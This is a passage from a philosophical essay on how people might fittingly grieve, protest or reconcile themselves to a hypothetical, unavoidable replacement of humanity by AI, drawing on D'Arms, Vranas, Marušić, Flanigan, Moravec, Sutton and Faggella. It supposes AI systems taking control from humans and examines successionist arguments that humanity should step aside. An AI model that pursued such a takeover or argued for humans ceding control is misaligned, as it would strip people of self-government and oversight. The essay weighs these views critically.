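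An attitude is fitting if its object merits it. Fear fits what is dangerous, and envy fits a rival who has something good that one lacks. In a 2000 paper, the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson warned against confusing whether an attitude is fitting with whether it is morally right to have it. According to Yao, they accused philosophers who infer one from the other of committing "the moralistic fallacy". Envying a friend may be mean, but that doesn't show that the friend has nothing to envy. A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of D'Arms and Jacobson's later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, gives the example of a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused by it.

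An attitude can also be useful when its object doesn't merit it, or harmful when its object does. Draper imagines being cornered by a beast that is more likely to attack if it senses fear. The danger merits fear, but Draper ought to avoid feeling any if possible. Hooker's *Fittingness and Well-Being* (2024) discusses an evil demon who would torture us unless we admired him. Admiring him would be very useful, but he doesn't merit it.

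"Grieving won't change anything" is a claim about whether grief is useful, not about whether the loss merits it. Critics of replacement would also confuse the two if they argued that the loss merits grief because public grief would push governments to treat people better during a handover. That effect would be a reason to encourage grief, but it wouldn't be evidence that the loss merits it. Similarly, a successionist can't show that replacement merits gladness by pointing out that cheerful people would enjoy the last human decades more.

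Whether replacement is avoidable affects which attitudes toward it are fitting. Hoping that governments will prevent it makes no sense if they can't, because people can only sensibly hope for what might happen. Grief can still be fitting, because people can lose something that nobody could have saved.

### "You ought to feel grateful"

People usually can't change how they feel just by deciding to, yet they often tell one another how they ought to feel. Roberts and Telech describe the problem this creates for gratitude. If a debt of gratitude is a duty to be grateful, and being grateful means feeling an emotion, then such debts seem to violate "ought implies can". The same problem arises if someone tells the shopkeeper in Lima that she ought to grieve for humanity or be glad about its successors.

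In *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, Vranas (2007) considers a man who hates a woman who saved his daughter's life. A friend tells him he ought to feel grateful to her. The friend may mean that he has a duty to behave gratefully, for example by thanking her, and to do what he can to replace his hatred with gratitude over time. He can do both. But the friend may mean that he ought to be feeling grateful right now. In that case, Vranas thinks, the friend isn't saying he has a duty to do anything. The friend may be blaming him for not having cultivated gratitude earlier, or may mean only that gratitude would be fitting or good.

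This leaves open whether a person could have a duty to *feel* grateful, rather than to do something about it. Vranas (2018), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can Obey*, therefore extends the principle to duties of every kind. An agent has an unconditional duty only while she can make it the case that the duty is fulfilled. In one of his examples, Pauline wins the lottery and buys her nephew a château. Because of an irreversible biochemical imbalance, the nephew can never feel gratitude, so he has no duty to feel it. Most people can learn to be grateful, but they normally can't make themselves feel grateful on the spot, so they normally have no duty to do so.

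Bradley agrees that "ought to feel" need not imply "can". He takes the phrase to refer to the feelings that best fit the situation, setting aside the person's limitations.

*Obligations of Feeling* defends the opposing view, that people can owe one another feelings. Its main evidence is that people blame one another for what they feel. When a head injury forced the quarterback Matt Cassel out of an American football game, some of his own team's fans cheered. His teammate Eric Winston condemned them, including anyone who "even smiled". He seems to have blamed them for being happy about the injury, not just for cheering.

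In another of the essay's examples, a mother sells her only car and works overtime for years to send her son to college. He wrongly thinks she did it without much regard for what he wanted. He says all the right things to her, but he isn't grateful. At his graduation he realises his mistake, and it would make sense for him to apologise. Since he never behaved badly, he would be apologising for not having felt grateful.

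A defender of duties to feel has to explain why it sounds absurd to order someone to be grateful. Even if the son could become grateful on command, his mother wouldn't get what she wanted, because she wants him to be grateful for her sacrifices, not because she told him to be. Demanding a compliment fails for the same reason. So demanding a feeling can sound absurd for a reason other than the obvious one, that nobody can obey, and the absurdity doesn't show that nobody owes the feeling.

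This is a good explanation, but it doesn't settle the dispute with Vranas, which is about people who can't have the feeling at all. The son might have become grateful earlier if he had thought harder about what his mother had done, but no amount of thought would make the nephew grateful. Vranas says that when it makes sense to blame ungrateful people, we blame them for failing to cultivate gratitude, which explains why it makes no sense to blame the nephew. The philosopher Robert Adams disagreed, arguing that we blame people chiefly for their present state of mind, not for earlier neglect. He may be right about the son. But Adams also thought that blame can make sense when a person has violated no duty, and if so, blaming people for their feelings doesn't show that they have duties to have certain feelings.

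If the shopkeeper can't grieve for humanity, perhaps because keeping the shop open takes all her energy, she is probably not failing in any duty. She may have related duties she can fulfil, such as not mocking a neighbour who grieves. But the loss may still merit grief even if she can't feel it.

### If "bad" means "what people ought to regret"

Some philosophers define good and bad in terms of attitudes. If "bad" means "what people ought to regret", there seems to be a new argument from inability to the conclusion that something isn't bad:

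1. An outcome is bad only if people ought to regret it.
2. People ought to regret something only if they can.
3. So if nobody can regret an outcome, it isn't bad.

Even if this argument works, it doesn't apply to most unavoidable outcomes, because people can regret things they can't prevent. It would apply to replacement only if nobody could regret it, for example because the AI systems had given everyone a drug that made regret impossible. But then the argument would prove too much, because it would imply that a government could keep a massacre from being bad by putting the same drug in the water supply.

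The argument mistakenly treats "ought to regret" as a duty. Someone who defines "bad" as "what we ought to regret" should mean that bad things *merit* regret, and something can merit regret even if nobody is able to regret it.

Even this version of the definition covers only one use of "bad". As Draper's lamp shows, an outcome can be much worse than the alternative without meriting regret. So replacement could be worse than human continuation even if it merits no regret.

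### Regret, agent-regret and remorse

Anyone who hears about a fatal accident can regret that it happened. Bernard Williams thought that the person who caused it feels something more, even if he wasn't at fault. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman 2014) describes Williams's example of a lorry driver who is sober, attentive and driving at a safe speed when he kills a child who darts out in front of him. We would expect the driver to feel something like self-reproach, which Williams called agent-regret, and we would think something was wrong with him if he felt nothing.

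The driver can feel agent-regret without believing that he did anything wrong. He can believe, correctly, that he killed a child, and wish that he hadn't. His regret need not be irrational, then, though it may look like self-reproach for something he couldn't help. Remorse does involve the belief that one has done wrong, so it would be fitting if the driver had been reading his messages at the time.

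The shopkeeper can regret replacement as an onlooker regrets the accident. Agent-regret seems out of place unless she thinks about the small ways she contributed, such as paying for a chatbot to do her accounts, and contributions that small merit slight regret at most.

An engineer who helped build the systems that took over is more like the driver. Suppose she worked on making AI systems more reliable, and had good reason to think this would help people stay in control. Instead, her work made companies and governments willing to hand over more and more decisions. She did nothing wrong given what she knew, so agent-regret is fitting but remorse isn't. If instead she knew her work was hastening replacement, and she had a duty not to take part, then she has reason for remorse over taking part, even if she had no duty to prevent replacement because nobody could.

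Even if replacement would have happened without her, she is still a participant. If the lorry driver learned that a bus close behind him would have hit the child anyway, it would still be true that he killed the child, and he would hardly feel that the accident had nothing to do with him.

Engineers who have reason for remorse may see themselves as being like a lorry driver who blamelessly caused harm, because people sympathise with someone in that position. The claim that nobody could have stopped the replacement makes this easier, since it is equally true whether or not the engineers knew what they were doing.

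A person who tried to stop replacement is in a different position. A diplomat who spent ten years working for the treaty that the minister voted down, for example, didn't help cause replacement, so neither agent-regret nor remorse seems fitting, except perhaps over particular mistakes, such as spending a year on the wrong delegation. But she may still feel that she has failed.

LSE's *Rocks and Hard Places* defends a similar feeling in someone who has to choose between killing patients without their consent and abandoning them. She can't be blamed, but her feeling that she has failed "isn't misplaced", because she faced a moral requirement that was impossible to meet. Anyone who accepts "ought implies can" has to reject this explanation. A simpler explanation in the diplomat's case is that she tried to do something very important and didn't succeed. A surgeon whose patient dies after a faultless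 operation has also failed in this sense. It is fitting for both of them to feel that they have failed, though neither has broken a duty.

### Why grief fades

Grief is more than regret, because people grieve only for what matters a great deal to them. *What is grief?*, a personal essay about the death of a friend, also distinguishes grief from sadness. A sad person still takes a secure world for granted, but when someone close to her dies, that world itself changes. This description fits some of what people might feel about replacement. They take it for granted that humans decide how things go, and they rely on this when they vote, campaign or choose a career, so losing it would change much more than one part of their lives.

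People don't usually grieve intensely forever. Marušić, in *The loss remains, so why does intense grief usually fade?*, writes about the death of his mother, who died unexpectedly at 55. He thought at the time that his life would always be full of pain over it, because she would remain dead and would continue to matter to him. To his surprise, the pain diminished. Marušić's *Do Reasons Expire?* turns this experience into a puzzle made up of four claims:

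- Grief is a response to reasons.
- The reason for his grief was his mother's death.
- Her death doesn't change over time.
- It isn't wrong for him to grieve less over time.

Each claim is plausible, but together they seem to imply that he is right to stop responding to a reason that is as good as ever. New Books Network's *On the Temporality of Emotions*, an introduction to his 2022 book on grief, anger and love, calls this a "puzzle of accommodation" and says he regards it as a general feature of our mental lives.

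It is good for people that grief fades, because endless grief would ruin their lives, but this doesn't explain how less grief could be the fitting response to the same loss. Someone could also be better off forgetting her mother entirely, and that wouldn't make forgetting her fitting.

A better answer is that grief is partly a process with a task to complete. Maden (2025), in *Michael Cholbi on Grief, Identity Crisis, and What We Learn from Loss*, summarises the philosopher Michael Cholbi's view that grief is an active process with several stages, in which people deeply reshape their identities. Such a process can end even though the dead person doesn't come back. But this view makes grief sound as if it were mainly about the person grieving. Marušić was grieving for his mother, not for his own former identity.

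Marušić thinks grief involves a "double vision" of the dead and the bereaved. He sees a loss no smaller than before when he thinks about his mother, but he can also think about himself as a bereaved person and see that his grief will pass. Understanding why it passes doesn't give him a reason, when he thinks about her, to mind her death less.

The puzzle may be less serious because an attitude can be fitting without being required. A good joke is still funny the twentieth time, but nobody makes a mistake by not laughing. Similarly, grief for his mother may remain fitting for as long as he lives without his being at fault whenever he thinks about something else. This doesn't fully solve the puzzle, because we would find it strange if he had stopped grieving after a day, and it is hard to say why a day is too short but five years isn't.

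If grief can rightly fade while a loss stays the same size, then its fading isn't evidence that the loss was small. Suppose AI replaces humanity in 2040, many people are distraught, and by 2060 hardly anyone is. The recovery would be good evidence that people in 2060 aren't suffering much, but a successionist couldn't conclude from it that replacement wasn't so bad. It would be no better a guide to what they lost than Marušić's recovery is to the value of his mother's life. Grief that never faded wouldn't prove that the loss was great either, since people can also grieve for too long over something small.

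### Grieving before the loss

People often start to grieve before a death, for example when a parent has dementia. This is sometimes called anticipatory grief, but the personal journal entry *Varieties of Grieving* suggests that the term is not quite right, because part of the loss has already happened. The person is still there, but conversations become narrower, and the two of them can no longer make plans together or ask each other for advice as before.

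Some grief about AI may be for losses that have already happened rather than anticipated ones. Ordinary grief is fitting for a translator who has lost her profession to machines, even if she also expects machines to take over everything else.

It is harder to say whether people can fittingly grieve for something they haven't lost yet. A woman whose husband has a month to live may already be grieving for the years they won't have together. Her grief seems fitting, because she knows what she is going to lose and nothing can prevent it. This counts against the view that people should feel only dread before a loss and grieve afterwards.

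If the doctors gave her husband an even chance of recovery, it would be fitting for her to fear for him but too soon to mourn him. So the fact that nobody can prevent a loss is no reason not to grieve for it, and may even be what makes early grief fitting. In the story about the minister, people who grieve for human rule in 2035 are like the wife whose husband is certain to die. People who grieved for it in 2028, when a treaty could still have saved it, were mourning too soon. Mourning too soon could do harm, because people who believe something is already lost tend to stop trying to save it.

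If replacement involves extinction, humans can mourn humanity only in advance. In *Imagining the End* (2022), the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear recalls hearing an academic say of a future without humans, "We will not be missed!" People laughed. The remark could be a prediction that nobody will be around to miss us, or a judgement that we don't deserve to be missed.

The prediction may be wrong in the case of AI succession, since human survivors or the successors themselves might miss the world that humans ran. Even if it is right, the end of humanity could still merit grief, as a hermit's death can even if nobody ever hears of it. The judgement is more serious, because humans have done terrible things to one another and to other animals. But people mourn difficult fathers without pretending that they were good ones, and may miss only the best of them. Lear values mourning partly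 because mourners keep hold of what was good in what they have lost. That can be worth doing even if humanity wasn't good overall.

### Whether there is one right way to feel

So far we have assumed that some feelings fit a loss better than others. In his essay *Dying*, J. David Velleman questions this in the case of one's own death. He writes that he no longer knows what is at stake in the philosophical debate about whether death is a harm. People can tell the end of their lives as a story about missing out on the future, running out of time or becoming only a memory, or as a story about laying down their burdens. He doesn't know what it would mean for one of these stories, or the feeling that goes with it, to be the right one. He thinks he would feel deprived if he became immortal, because he has been expecting his death for so long.

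D'Arms describes a view of emotions on which this makes sense. He takes Velleman to hold that an emotional reaction starts as a rather shapeless excitement and can become any of several emotions, depending on how a person understands her situation.

Replacement can also be told in many ways, including as an eviction, as children taking over the family business, or as a chance to put down responsibilities that humans never handled well. If Velleman's claim about death also holds for replacement, then successionists who are glad and critics who grieve can't call each other's reactions wrong.

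But he allows that some stories contain mistakes. People who expect a refreshing night's sleep when they lay down their burdens are wrong about what death is like. Stories about replacement can be wrong too. If the successors have no experiences, it is a mistake to think of them as children who will enjoy running the business, and gladness that depends on this isn't fitting. If the handover is peaceful, grief over an imagined massacre isn't fitting either. Since people disagree so much about what AI successors would be like, many of their feelings about replacement probably depend on factual claims that could turn out to be false.

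Velleman is also writing about his own death. He may be free to see it as a relief, but his doctor is less free to see it that way. Replacement would happen to everyone, so people's feelings about it are partly feelings about what others lose. The shopkeeper might be relieved to stop worrying about elections, but if the engineer feels only relief about the shopkeeper losing her vote, the engineer is overlooking something.

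Different feelings can also fit different parts of the same event. When a man dies after a long illness, his daughter may be relieved that his pain is over and grieve that he is gone, and she doesn't have to decide which feeling is correct.

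## Protest when it cannot change the outcome

Protest, unlike grief, usually involves accusing someone. Suppose that in 2035, when nobody can prevent AI from replacing humanity in 2040, the shopkeeper in Lima joins a march against the minister and the companies that brought this about. She knows that marching won't prevent the replacement, so if she has a reason to march, it must be something other than prevention.

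In *Symbolic protest and calculated silence*, Hill (1991) describes a sharp disagreement about protests that cannot change the outcome. Some people admire anyone who denounces an injustice at a risk to herself, whatever the results. Others judge acts by their probable consequences, so they think it foolish to take risks for a protest that helps nobody, and they suspect the protester of wanting to look morally pure.

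### Reasons to protest without hope

When Frederick Douglass was enslaved, a "slave breaker" named Covey asked him whether he meant to keep resisting. Douglass answered that he did, "come what might". Covey never harmed him again, but Flanigan (2023) argues in *Futile Resistance as Protest* that Douglass's resistance was called for whether or not it succeeded.

The philosopher Bernard Boxill holds that people should protest against wrongs done to them, even if this brings no relief and leads to further injury, because protesting expresses a person's self-respecting concern for herself and gives her evidence that she has self-respect. Crooked Timber's *Self-respect, justice and black resistance* (2020) explains that she might need this evidence because oppression can make people doubt their claim to equal moral status.

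The point about evidence can't be the whole explanation, because a person who never doubted her worth seems to have just as much reason to protest. More plausibly, she affirms her standing by protesting, whether or not she needs reassurance. But replacement may not attack anyone's standing as slavery did. A peaceful replacement would take control from all humans alike, so it wouldn't mark the shopkeeper as inferior to her neighbours. If a few officials and companies decided her future without asking her, though, they treated her consent as unimportant, and she can object to that.

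According to Flanigan, Hill argues that people have a duty to dissociate themselves from evil, and that protest fulfils it. This argument applies better to an engineer who helped to build the AI systems than to a shopkeeper, whom nobody would mistake for a supporter if she stayed at home. But the engineer can't dissociate herself from the work by protesting if she keeps doing it, and resigning would be a much more convincing way to do so.

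Robert Adams, in his writing on symbolic value, holds that a person who cannot bring about something good can still stand for it. People who hold a vigil outside a prison during an execution may be doing this. His idea applies even if replacement is nobody's fault, since one can stand for something without accusing anyone. However, it gives no reason to prefer protest to other ways of standing for the good, such as looking after a library. It also doesn't show that replacement is bad, since a successionist could stand for what she thinks is good by publicly welcoming the successors.

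### Whom a protest accuses

Flanigan prefers to say that protest is the fitting response to a wrong that the victim can't overcome, much as gratitude is the fitting response to kindness. Protest can be fitting even if it produces nothing valuable, not even self-respect. But protesters have to direct it at whoever is responsible, keep it in proportion to the wrong, and express their rejection of the wrong adequately. A mumbled "no" may be an inadequate response to a grave injustice, just as a mumbled "thanks" is to someone who saved your life.

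On this account, nobody can fittingly protest against an earthquake. The same would be true of replacement if it were only a bad event, so a critic who wants to protest must show that some agents did wrong. The companies might answer that none of them could have prevented it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing consensus among American AI developers that a slowdown may soon be necessary, but that no laboratory can risk slowing down alone.

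Suppose ten people each pour a bottle of poison into a village well, knowing what the others are doing, and six bottles are enough to kill everyone. Each can truthfully say that the villagers would have died without his bottle. If that were a complete defence, nobody would have wronged the villagers, which is very hard to believe. It is more plausible that the ten did wrong together, because together they could have spared the village, and that each did wrong by knowingly taking part, because he could have kept his bottle closed. Both explanations are consistent with "ought implies can".

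AI companies differ from the poisoners in what they intend and believe. A company may think its system will benefit people, or that a more reckless rival would take its place if it stopped. If it had good reason to think so, it may have done no wrong, and protest against it would be unfitting even if replacement is terrible. But if its leaders privately expected a disaster and told the public otherwise, they are much closer to the poisoners.

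Flanigan thinks that violence can be a fitting protest against the gravest wrongs. *Radical Protest and Moral Justification* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives the example of the Warsaw ghetto in 1943, where Jewish residents fought back although they would almost certainly die. This does not support attacks on people who work in AI. The residents were fighting people who had come to kill them, whereas an AI company's staff have attacked nobody, and many of them may have had good reason to think their work was beneficial. Flanigan also thinks that other considerations can override fittingness.

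Successionists, too, can fittingly protest only if somebody has done wrong. If governments irreversibly banned advanced AI, a successionist might fittingly protest on behalf of patients whom AI would have cured, provided the ban wronged them. She couldn't fittingly protest on behalf of the successors, because nobody can wrong beings that never exist.

### Vanity, closed windows and impossible demands

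Some people who protest without hope of success may only want to feel pure, but that doesn't show that there is no good reason to protest, just as the vanity of some donors doesn't show that there is no good reason to give to charity. Harm to others is a more serious worry. The shopkeeper's march could lead officials to treat her neighbours worse during the handover. Flanigan allows victims to stay silent to avoid further wrongs, and where others would suffer, silence may be better than protest, even if the protest is fitting.

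A march might also do some good without preventing anything. LSE's *What's the point of protest* (2023) points out that protests can stimulate public debate and show solidarity in a way that people find meaningful. It also argues that small protests, like small amounts of carbon, can matter a great deal together. Even together they can't prevent replacement, by assumption, but they might lead to better treatment for those who live through it.

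Another objection is that protest is empty if nobody is listening. Flanigan agrees that "shouting into the void" isn't fitting protest, though it may be cathartic or poetic, but suggests that it may be enough that the target *could* listen. On that view, the shopkeeper can protest outside the minister's office even if the minister has closed the window. By 2080 the minister and everyone else responsible will probably be dead, and people will still be able to condemn them, but only to one another.

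The hardest objection is that protesters demand something impossible. Flanigan's other examples include the White Rose, whose members distributed anti-Nazi pamphlets in Munich in 1942, and the man who stood in front of a line of tanks in Tiananmen Square in 1989. These protesters had little power to make anyone stop, but the people they opposed could have stopped. Covey, too, could have left Douglass alone. In 2035 the minister can't prevent replacement even if the march changes her mind. Protesters who say "Stop this!" are therefore asking her to do something she can't do, and Flanigan's examples don't show that such a demand makes sense.

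The shopkeeper can avoid the problem by saying "You had no right to do this," which refers to 2029, when the minister could have voted differently, or "Publish what you knew," which the minister can still do. Only someone who believes, like Tessman, that moral requirements can bind people who cannot meet them should insist on "Stop this!" as a literal demand.

### Keeping a standard that nobody can meet

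It is a separate question whether it also makes sense to stay committed to human self-government when it is no longer possible. In *Who Am I to Uphold Unrealizable Normative Claims?*, Kühler (2013) discusses demands that people make on themselves. For example, a tutor is committed to giving every student detailed feedback on every paper, but sometimes there are too many papers to do so. If "ought" implies "can", she seems confused about what she can require of herself.

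The usual answer is that her commitment is just an ideal, so she only has to do her best. Kühler asks where the requirement to do her best comes from. If the ideal isn't binding, it is only advice and can't require her to do her best. If she makes it binding by changing it to "give detailed feedback when there is time", she fully meets it in weeks when she has no time, and can regret the missing feedback only as an onlooker would. He concludes that she isn't confused, and that whether to keep a standard one can't meet is a practical question.

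Kühler supports this by distinguishing descriptions from demands. A map that shows a nonexistent bridge is wrong and should be corrected, but a plan for a bridge isn't wrong just because nobody has built it. Similarly, he thinks that when the world doesn't meet a demand, the fault is in the world, even if nobody can correct it.

This doesn't refute "ought implies can". A runner can train as hard as possible to get close to a world record without a duty to break it. Similarly, the tutor can measure her work against an ideal that isn't binding, and her duty to do her best can come from her job or her promise to her students. Kühler is more persuasive about why people shouldn't lower their ideals to what they can achieve. If people replaced "humans should govern themselves" with "humans should govern themselves as far as the AI systems allow", they would fully meet the new standard even after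 losing their last vote. If they keep the old standard, they can still see what they have lost and which remaining freedoms are most worth protecting.

Kühler accepts that keeping an unreachable standard is often stupid. It would be stupid, for instance, for people to neglect freedoms they could still protect because they were trying to win back ones they couldn't. He also thinks it is unfair to blame people for what they can't do through no fault of their own. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, an SS doctor at Auschwitz forces a mother to choose which of her two children will die. Kühler thinks agent-regret is appropriate for her but guilt isn't. So a protester may keep the standard of human self-government for everyone, but it would be unfair to use it to condemn people who never had the power to uphold it.

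### An open letter and a small chance

On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,224 a day later, according to the blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories warn that AI systems may soon automate AI research and improve faster than people can understand or control. They ask the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" that progress.

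The appeal reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) differs from the shopkeeper's protest. Its signatories aren't asking any company to slow down now. They want governments to be able to slow everyone down later, which makes sense only if they think the outcome can still change. They also accuse nobody, which is unsurprising given that they include Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

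The letter weakens the excuse that a company can't safely stop alone, because such a company can still ask for an arrangement under which everyone stops and say that it would comply. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally" and that people must therefore coordinate to survive. He wrote "willing", not "able", and the training pauses later that summer showed that individual companies can stop at least briefly.

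A nearer case to hopeless protest is the post *MIRI announces new "Death With Dignity" strategy*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published on April Fools' Day 2022. He thought humanity had almost no chance of surviving advanced AI, and proposed that people should help it to "die with dignity". This sounds like a proposal to give up, but he measured dignity by the logarithm of humanity's odds of survival. If the probability of survival is p, then:

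Log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p))

Raising p from 0.1% to 0.2% roughly doubles the odds and adds about one unit of dignity. Raising it from 0.01% to 0.02% also adds about one unit, although the increase is a tenth as large. People can therefore make progress on this scale even when success is very unlikely, which may keep them from becoming discouraged. But they earn dignity only by improving the odds. If p is exactly zero, the logarithm is undefined and there are no odds to improve.

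A small chance of survival thus gives people a reason to work for it that depends on success. They have no such reason if survival is impossible, however much is at stake. With eight billion people alive, raising the probability of survival by one in a million would save 8,000 lives on average. A small chance also makes hope possible, and it may support a duty to try even if people have too little control to have a duty to succeed. The reason isn't always strong, though. Raising the probability by one in a thousand trillion would save less than a hundred-thousandth of a life on average, which would hardly justify an afternoon's work.

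People seldom know that the chance of preventing replacement is zero. If the shopkeeper thinks it might still be preventable, she should compare the march with other actions, such as writing to a member of parliament, which may be more effective. If she is certain nobody can prevent it, that comparison no longer matters, and she can choose the protest that best expresses what the minister and the companies did wrong.

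## Reconciliation with a future one did not want

Suppose that by 2037 the shopkeeper in Lima has stopped marching. When a neighbour asks her why, she says that she has accepted the replacement. She could mean any of four things:

1. She believes it will happen.
2. She has stopped fighting it.
3. She is at peace with it.
4. She thinks it is good.

A woman with an incurable disease might go through the first three without reaching the fourth. She may believe her doctors when they tell her she will die by spring, and still try every experimental drug. Later she may stop the drugs because they make her too ill to see her friends. In her last weeks she may be calm. She can do all this without thinking it good that she is dying at forty, and her friends would misunderstand her if they took her calm for approval.

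People can also accept that AI will replace humanity without wanting it to. Patel agreed with Richard Sutton that succession is coming but still worried about it. *Why I am not a successionist* goes further, accepting that if human extinction is nearly inevitable, it is worth trying to build a worthy AI successor. But it denies that people should prefer such a successor to their own descendants. These positions are consistent, just as a person can write a will carefully without wanting to die.

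If nobody can prevent replacement, that is a reason to believe it will happen and usually a reason to stop trying to prevent it. It may also help people to be at peace, since many find it easier to be calm about what they can't change. But it is not a reason to think replacement is good. Someone might object that people can be at peace with something only if they think it is somehow all right. Some people find peace by thinking that something is all right, but it may not be the thing they can't change. The dying woman may think she has had a good life, which is a judgement about her life and not about the disease.

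### Moravec, Sutton and Faggella

The roboticist Hans Moravec has long recommended welcoming humanity's replacement by machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he described a future in which humanity's "own artificial progeny" have usurped it. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, a summary of a later book, he wrote that the development of intelligent machines is "a near-term inevitability", barring cataclysms, and that the machines could then quickly displace humans from existence. This alarms him less than it does many people, because he thinks of the machines as our children and humanity's best hope for a long-term future. He thinks people should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

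In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) imagines that humans would get a retirement first. Robots do nearly all the work, governments tax the robot companies and pay everyone a pension, and the retirement age gradually falls towards birth. He likes the word "pension" because he is describing the "long, comfortable retirement of the original-model human race".

The journalist Charles Platt asked Moravec about people who want none of this. According to Platt's 1995 profile, *Superhumanism*, Moravec compared people like himself to mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder and said that the objectors would "get used to it". That predicts they will be at peace with the change, but his reasons for thinking it good are different. He expects the robots to continue us, to survive catastrophes that would kill biological humans, and to have more interesting lives than the "same old human soap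 opera". His welcome therefore depends on a claim about the successors' value rather than on inevitability, since these reasons would disappear if the unstoppable machines were going to be stupid and cruel.

Moravec also told Platt that nobody would impose the change by force, because people would be free to choose whether to buy each new kind of robot. But a customer who buys a robot chooses only whether to have a cleaner house, and the purchase gives her no choice about whether machines should displace humanity.

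In his interview with Patel, Sutton likewise gives reasons for optimism that don't depend on inevitability. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also suggests looking at AI from the universe's point of view. Dust and stars came first, then planets, then life, and now living things are producing designed beings. Living things can copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers understand what they make and can change it faster. Sutton thinks people should be proud of their part in this. But a later stage of the universe isn't better just because it is later, since the last stage may be cold and empty. His view also needs the claim that it would be good for the universe to contain designed minds.

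Sutton came closer to relying on inevitability in *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles. In the abstract, Sutton proposes viewing AI as the "inevitable next big step in the development of the universe", in which case people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". People can face something unavoidable with courage even if it is terrible, but pride requires an achievement. If somebody was bound to build superintelligence, the people who built it made less difference than they may think. The words "big step in the development" suggest progress, and Sutton may intend that progress, rather than inevitability, to justify the pride.

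Sutton told Patel that it feels like a choice whether to celebrate AI systems as our offspring or to be horrified that they aren't us, though he found it odd that such a strong feeling could be a choice. People can choose what to call the machines, and perhaps which of their features to dwell on, but choosing to be proud of them won't make them conscious or kind.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton also argued it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves, and proposed that humans should not resist the rise of AI. If the systems had interests of their own, he might well be right about slavery. But people could also avoid enslaving such systems by not building them, so even if slavery would be wrong, it doesn't follow that anyone should welcome successors.

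Dan Faggella, who runs the AI research firm Emerj, expects humanity to "fade out" fairly soon after AI reaches a human level of general ability. Sutner, in *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans*, quotes him as doubting that people will have much control over this, though they might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". These remarks only predict replacement and advise people how to live with it, but his idea of a "worthy successor" adds a standard for judging it. He defines such a successor as an entity with more capability, more intelligence, more ability to survive "and (subsequently) moral value than all of humanity". An AI system could be unstoppable without meeting this definition, so whether Faggella would welcome it, too, depends on its value.

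The definition's weak point is the word "subsequently", which suggests that moral value follows from the other three qualities. Conquerors have often been more capable than the people they conquered and better at surviving, but their lives didn't matter more. Shapiro (2026) makes a related objection in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, that even if machines were superior, it wouldn't follow that they must take over the cosmos. Shapiro expects machines to surpass humans in every ability that matters, but doesn't think they should replace us or that they inevitably will.

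Faggella's interview series is about which posthuman minds deserve to steer the future. One episode, with the astronomer Martin Rees, is titled *If they're conscious, we should step aside*. According to the episode's description, Rees thinks the true tragedy would be wasting the chance to seed a far more diverse future, rather than losing our species. Someone can agree that wasting that chance would be the greater loss and still think that losing our species would be a loss.

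### Parents and their machine children

Moravec told Platt that the robots won't mean our extinction, just as a new generation of children doesn't mean the extinction of the adults before it. The comparison is partly right. Most parents expect their children to outlive them and to run things after they are gone, and few think this is bad. So a future isn't bad merely because someone else will be in charge of it. But parents can be glad that their children will outlive them without being glad that they themselves will die.

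Children also don't usually cause their parents' deaths, since people without children die too. AI successors, by contrast, would end human control. If humans would otherwise have run the world for another 10,000 years, humanity would lose those years of control because of its successors.

Moravec can reply that humanity is mortal too. He thinks biological humans will sooner or later face a comet, a disease or a change in the sun that they can't survive. If the comet were due next year, machines that could survive it would be much more like children who outlive their parents. But a catastrophe in the distant future is no reason for humanity to give up its place now, just as the farmer's eventual death is no reason for her to hand over her land at forty.

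Parents usually raise their children, too. Patel suggested to Sutton that although parents shouldn't plan for a son to become president, they can teach him to be honest and to refuse to do harm, and that people might treat AI similarly. If developers succeeded at this, the comparison with children would be much better. But nobody who thought of the machines as children should accept Moravec's own plan for them. In 1994, he thought there should be few qualms about keeping even far superior machines in "disenfranchised bondage", since people could build them to enjoy it.

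He also expects the future to belong to the "wild" machines that nobody controls. In one scenario he described to Platt, a company goes bankrupt and leaves its robotic research division running in space, where it evolves by itself. If its machines later came back, it would be hard to say that humanity had raised them.

*Why I am not a successionist* describes chimps who raise llamas for meat. The llamas eventually become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. However good they are, the llamas aren't the chimps' descendants. The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because today's systems learn from human writing and so inherit more from us than a llama would from a chimp. But it shows that successors can be good without being our kin. For people to feel like proud parents, as Moravec wants, AI would have to be both good and our kin, and the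 shopkeeper might still see it as somebody else's child.

### At home in a flawed world

People who reject the comparison with children may still want to come to terms with life after the replacement. The German philosopher G. W. F. Hegel wanted to reconcile people to the modern world of families, markets and states. In *Hegel's Social Philosophy* (1994), Michael Hardimon explains that reconciliation in this sense means being at home in one's world, which is more than resignation, or submitting to a world one still rejects.

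On Hardimon's reading, a social world is a home if people can live in it both as individuals with their own aims and as members of a community. Someone can feel like a stranger in a world that is in fact a home, perhaps because she doesn't understand how its institutions help her live freely. Philosophy can then reconcile her to that world by explaining its institutions. But if the world isn't a home, she is right to feel like a stranger, and an explanation that made her feel better would be deceptive.

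The world need not be perfect to be a home. Hegel knew that the modern world contained poverty and war, and he had no solution to poverty. A reconciled person can still think these things are bad and mind them, but she has to think that the world containing them is basically worth affirming.

This model fits the critic who values human continuation at 100 and a peaceful replacement at 60. She might find a world worth 60 good enough to live in wholeheartedly and still think it is 40 points worse than one in which humanity had continued. If the replacement was violent and left a world worth only 10, she may be right not to be reconciled to it.

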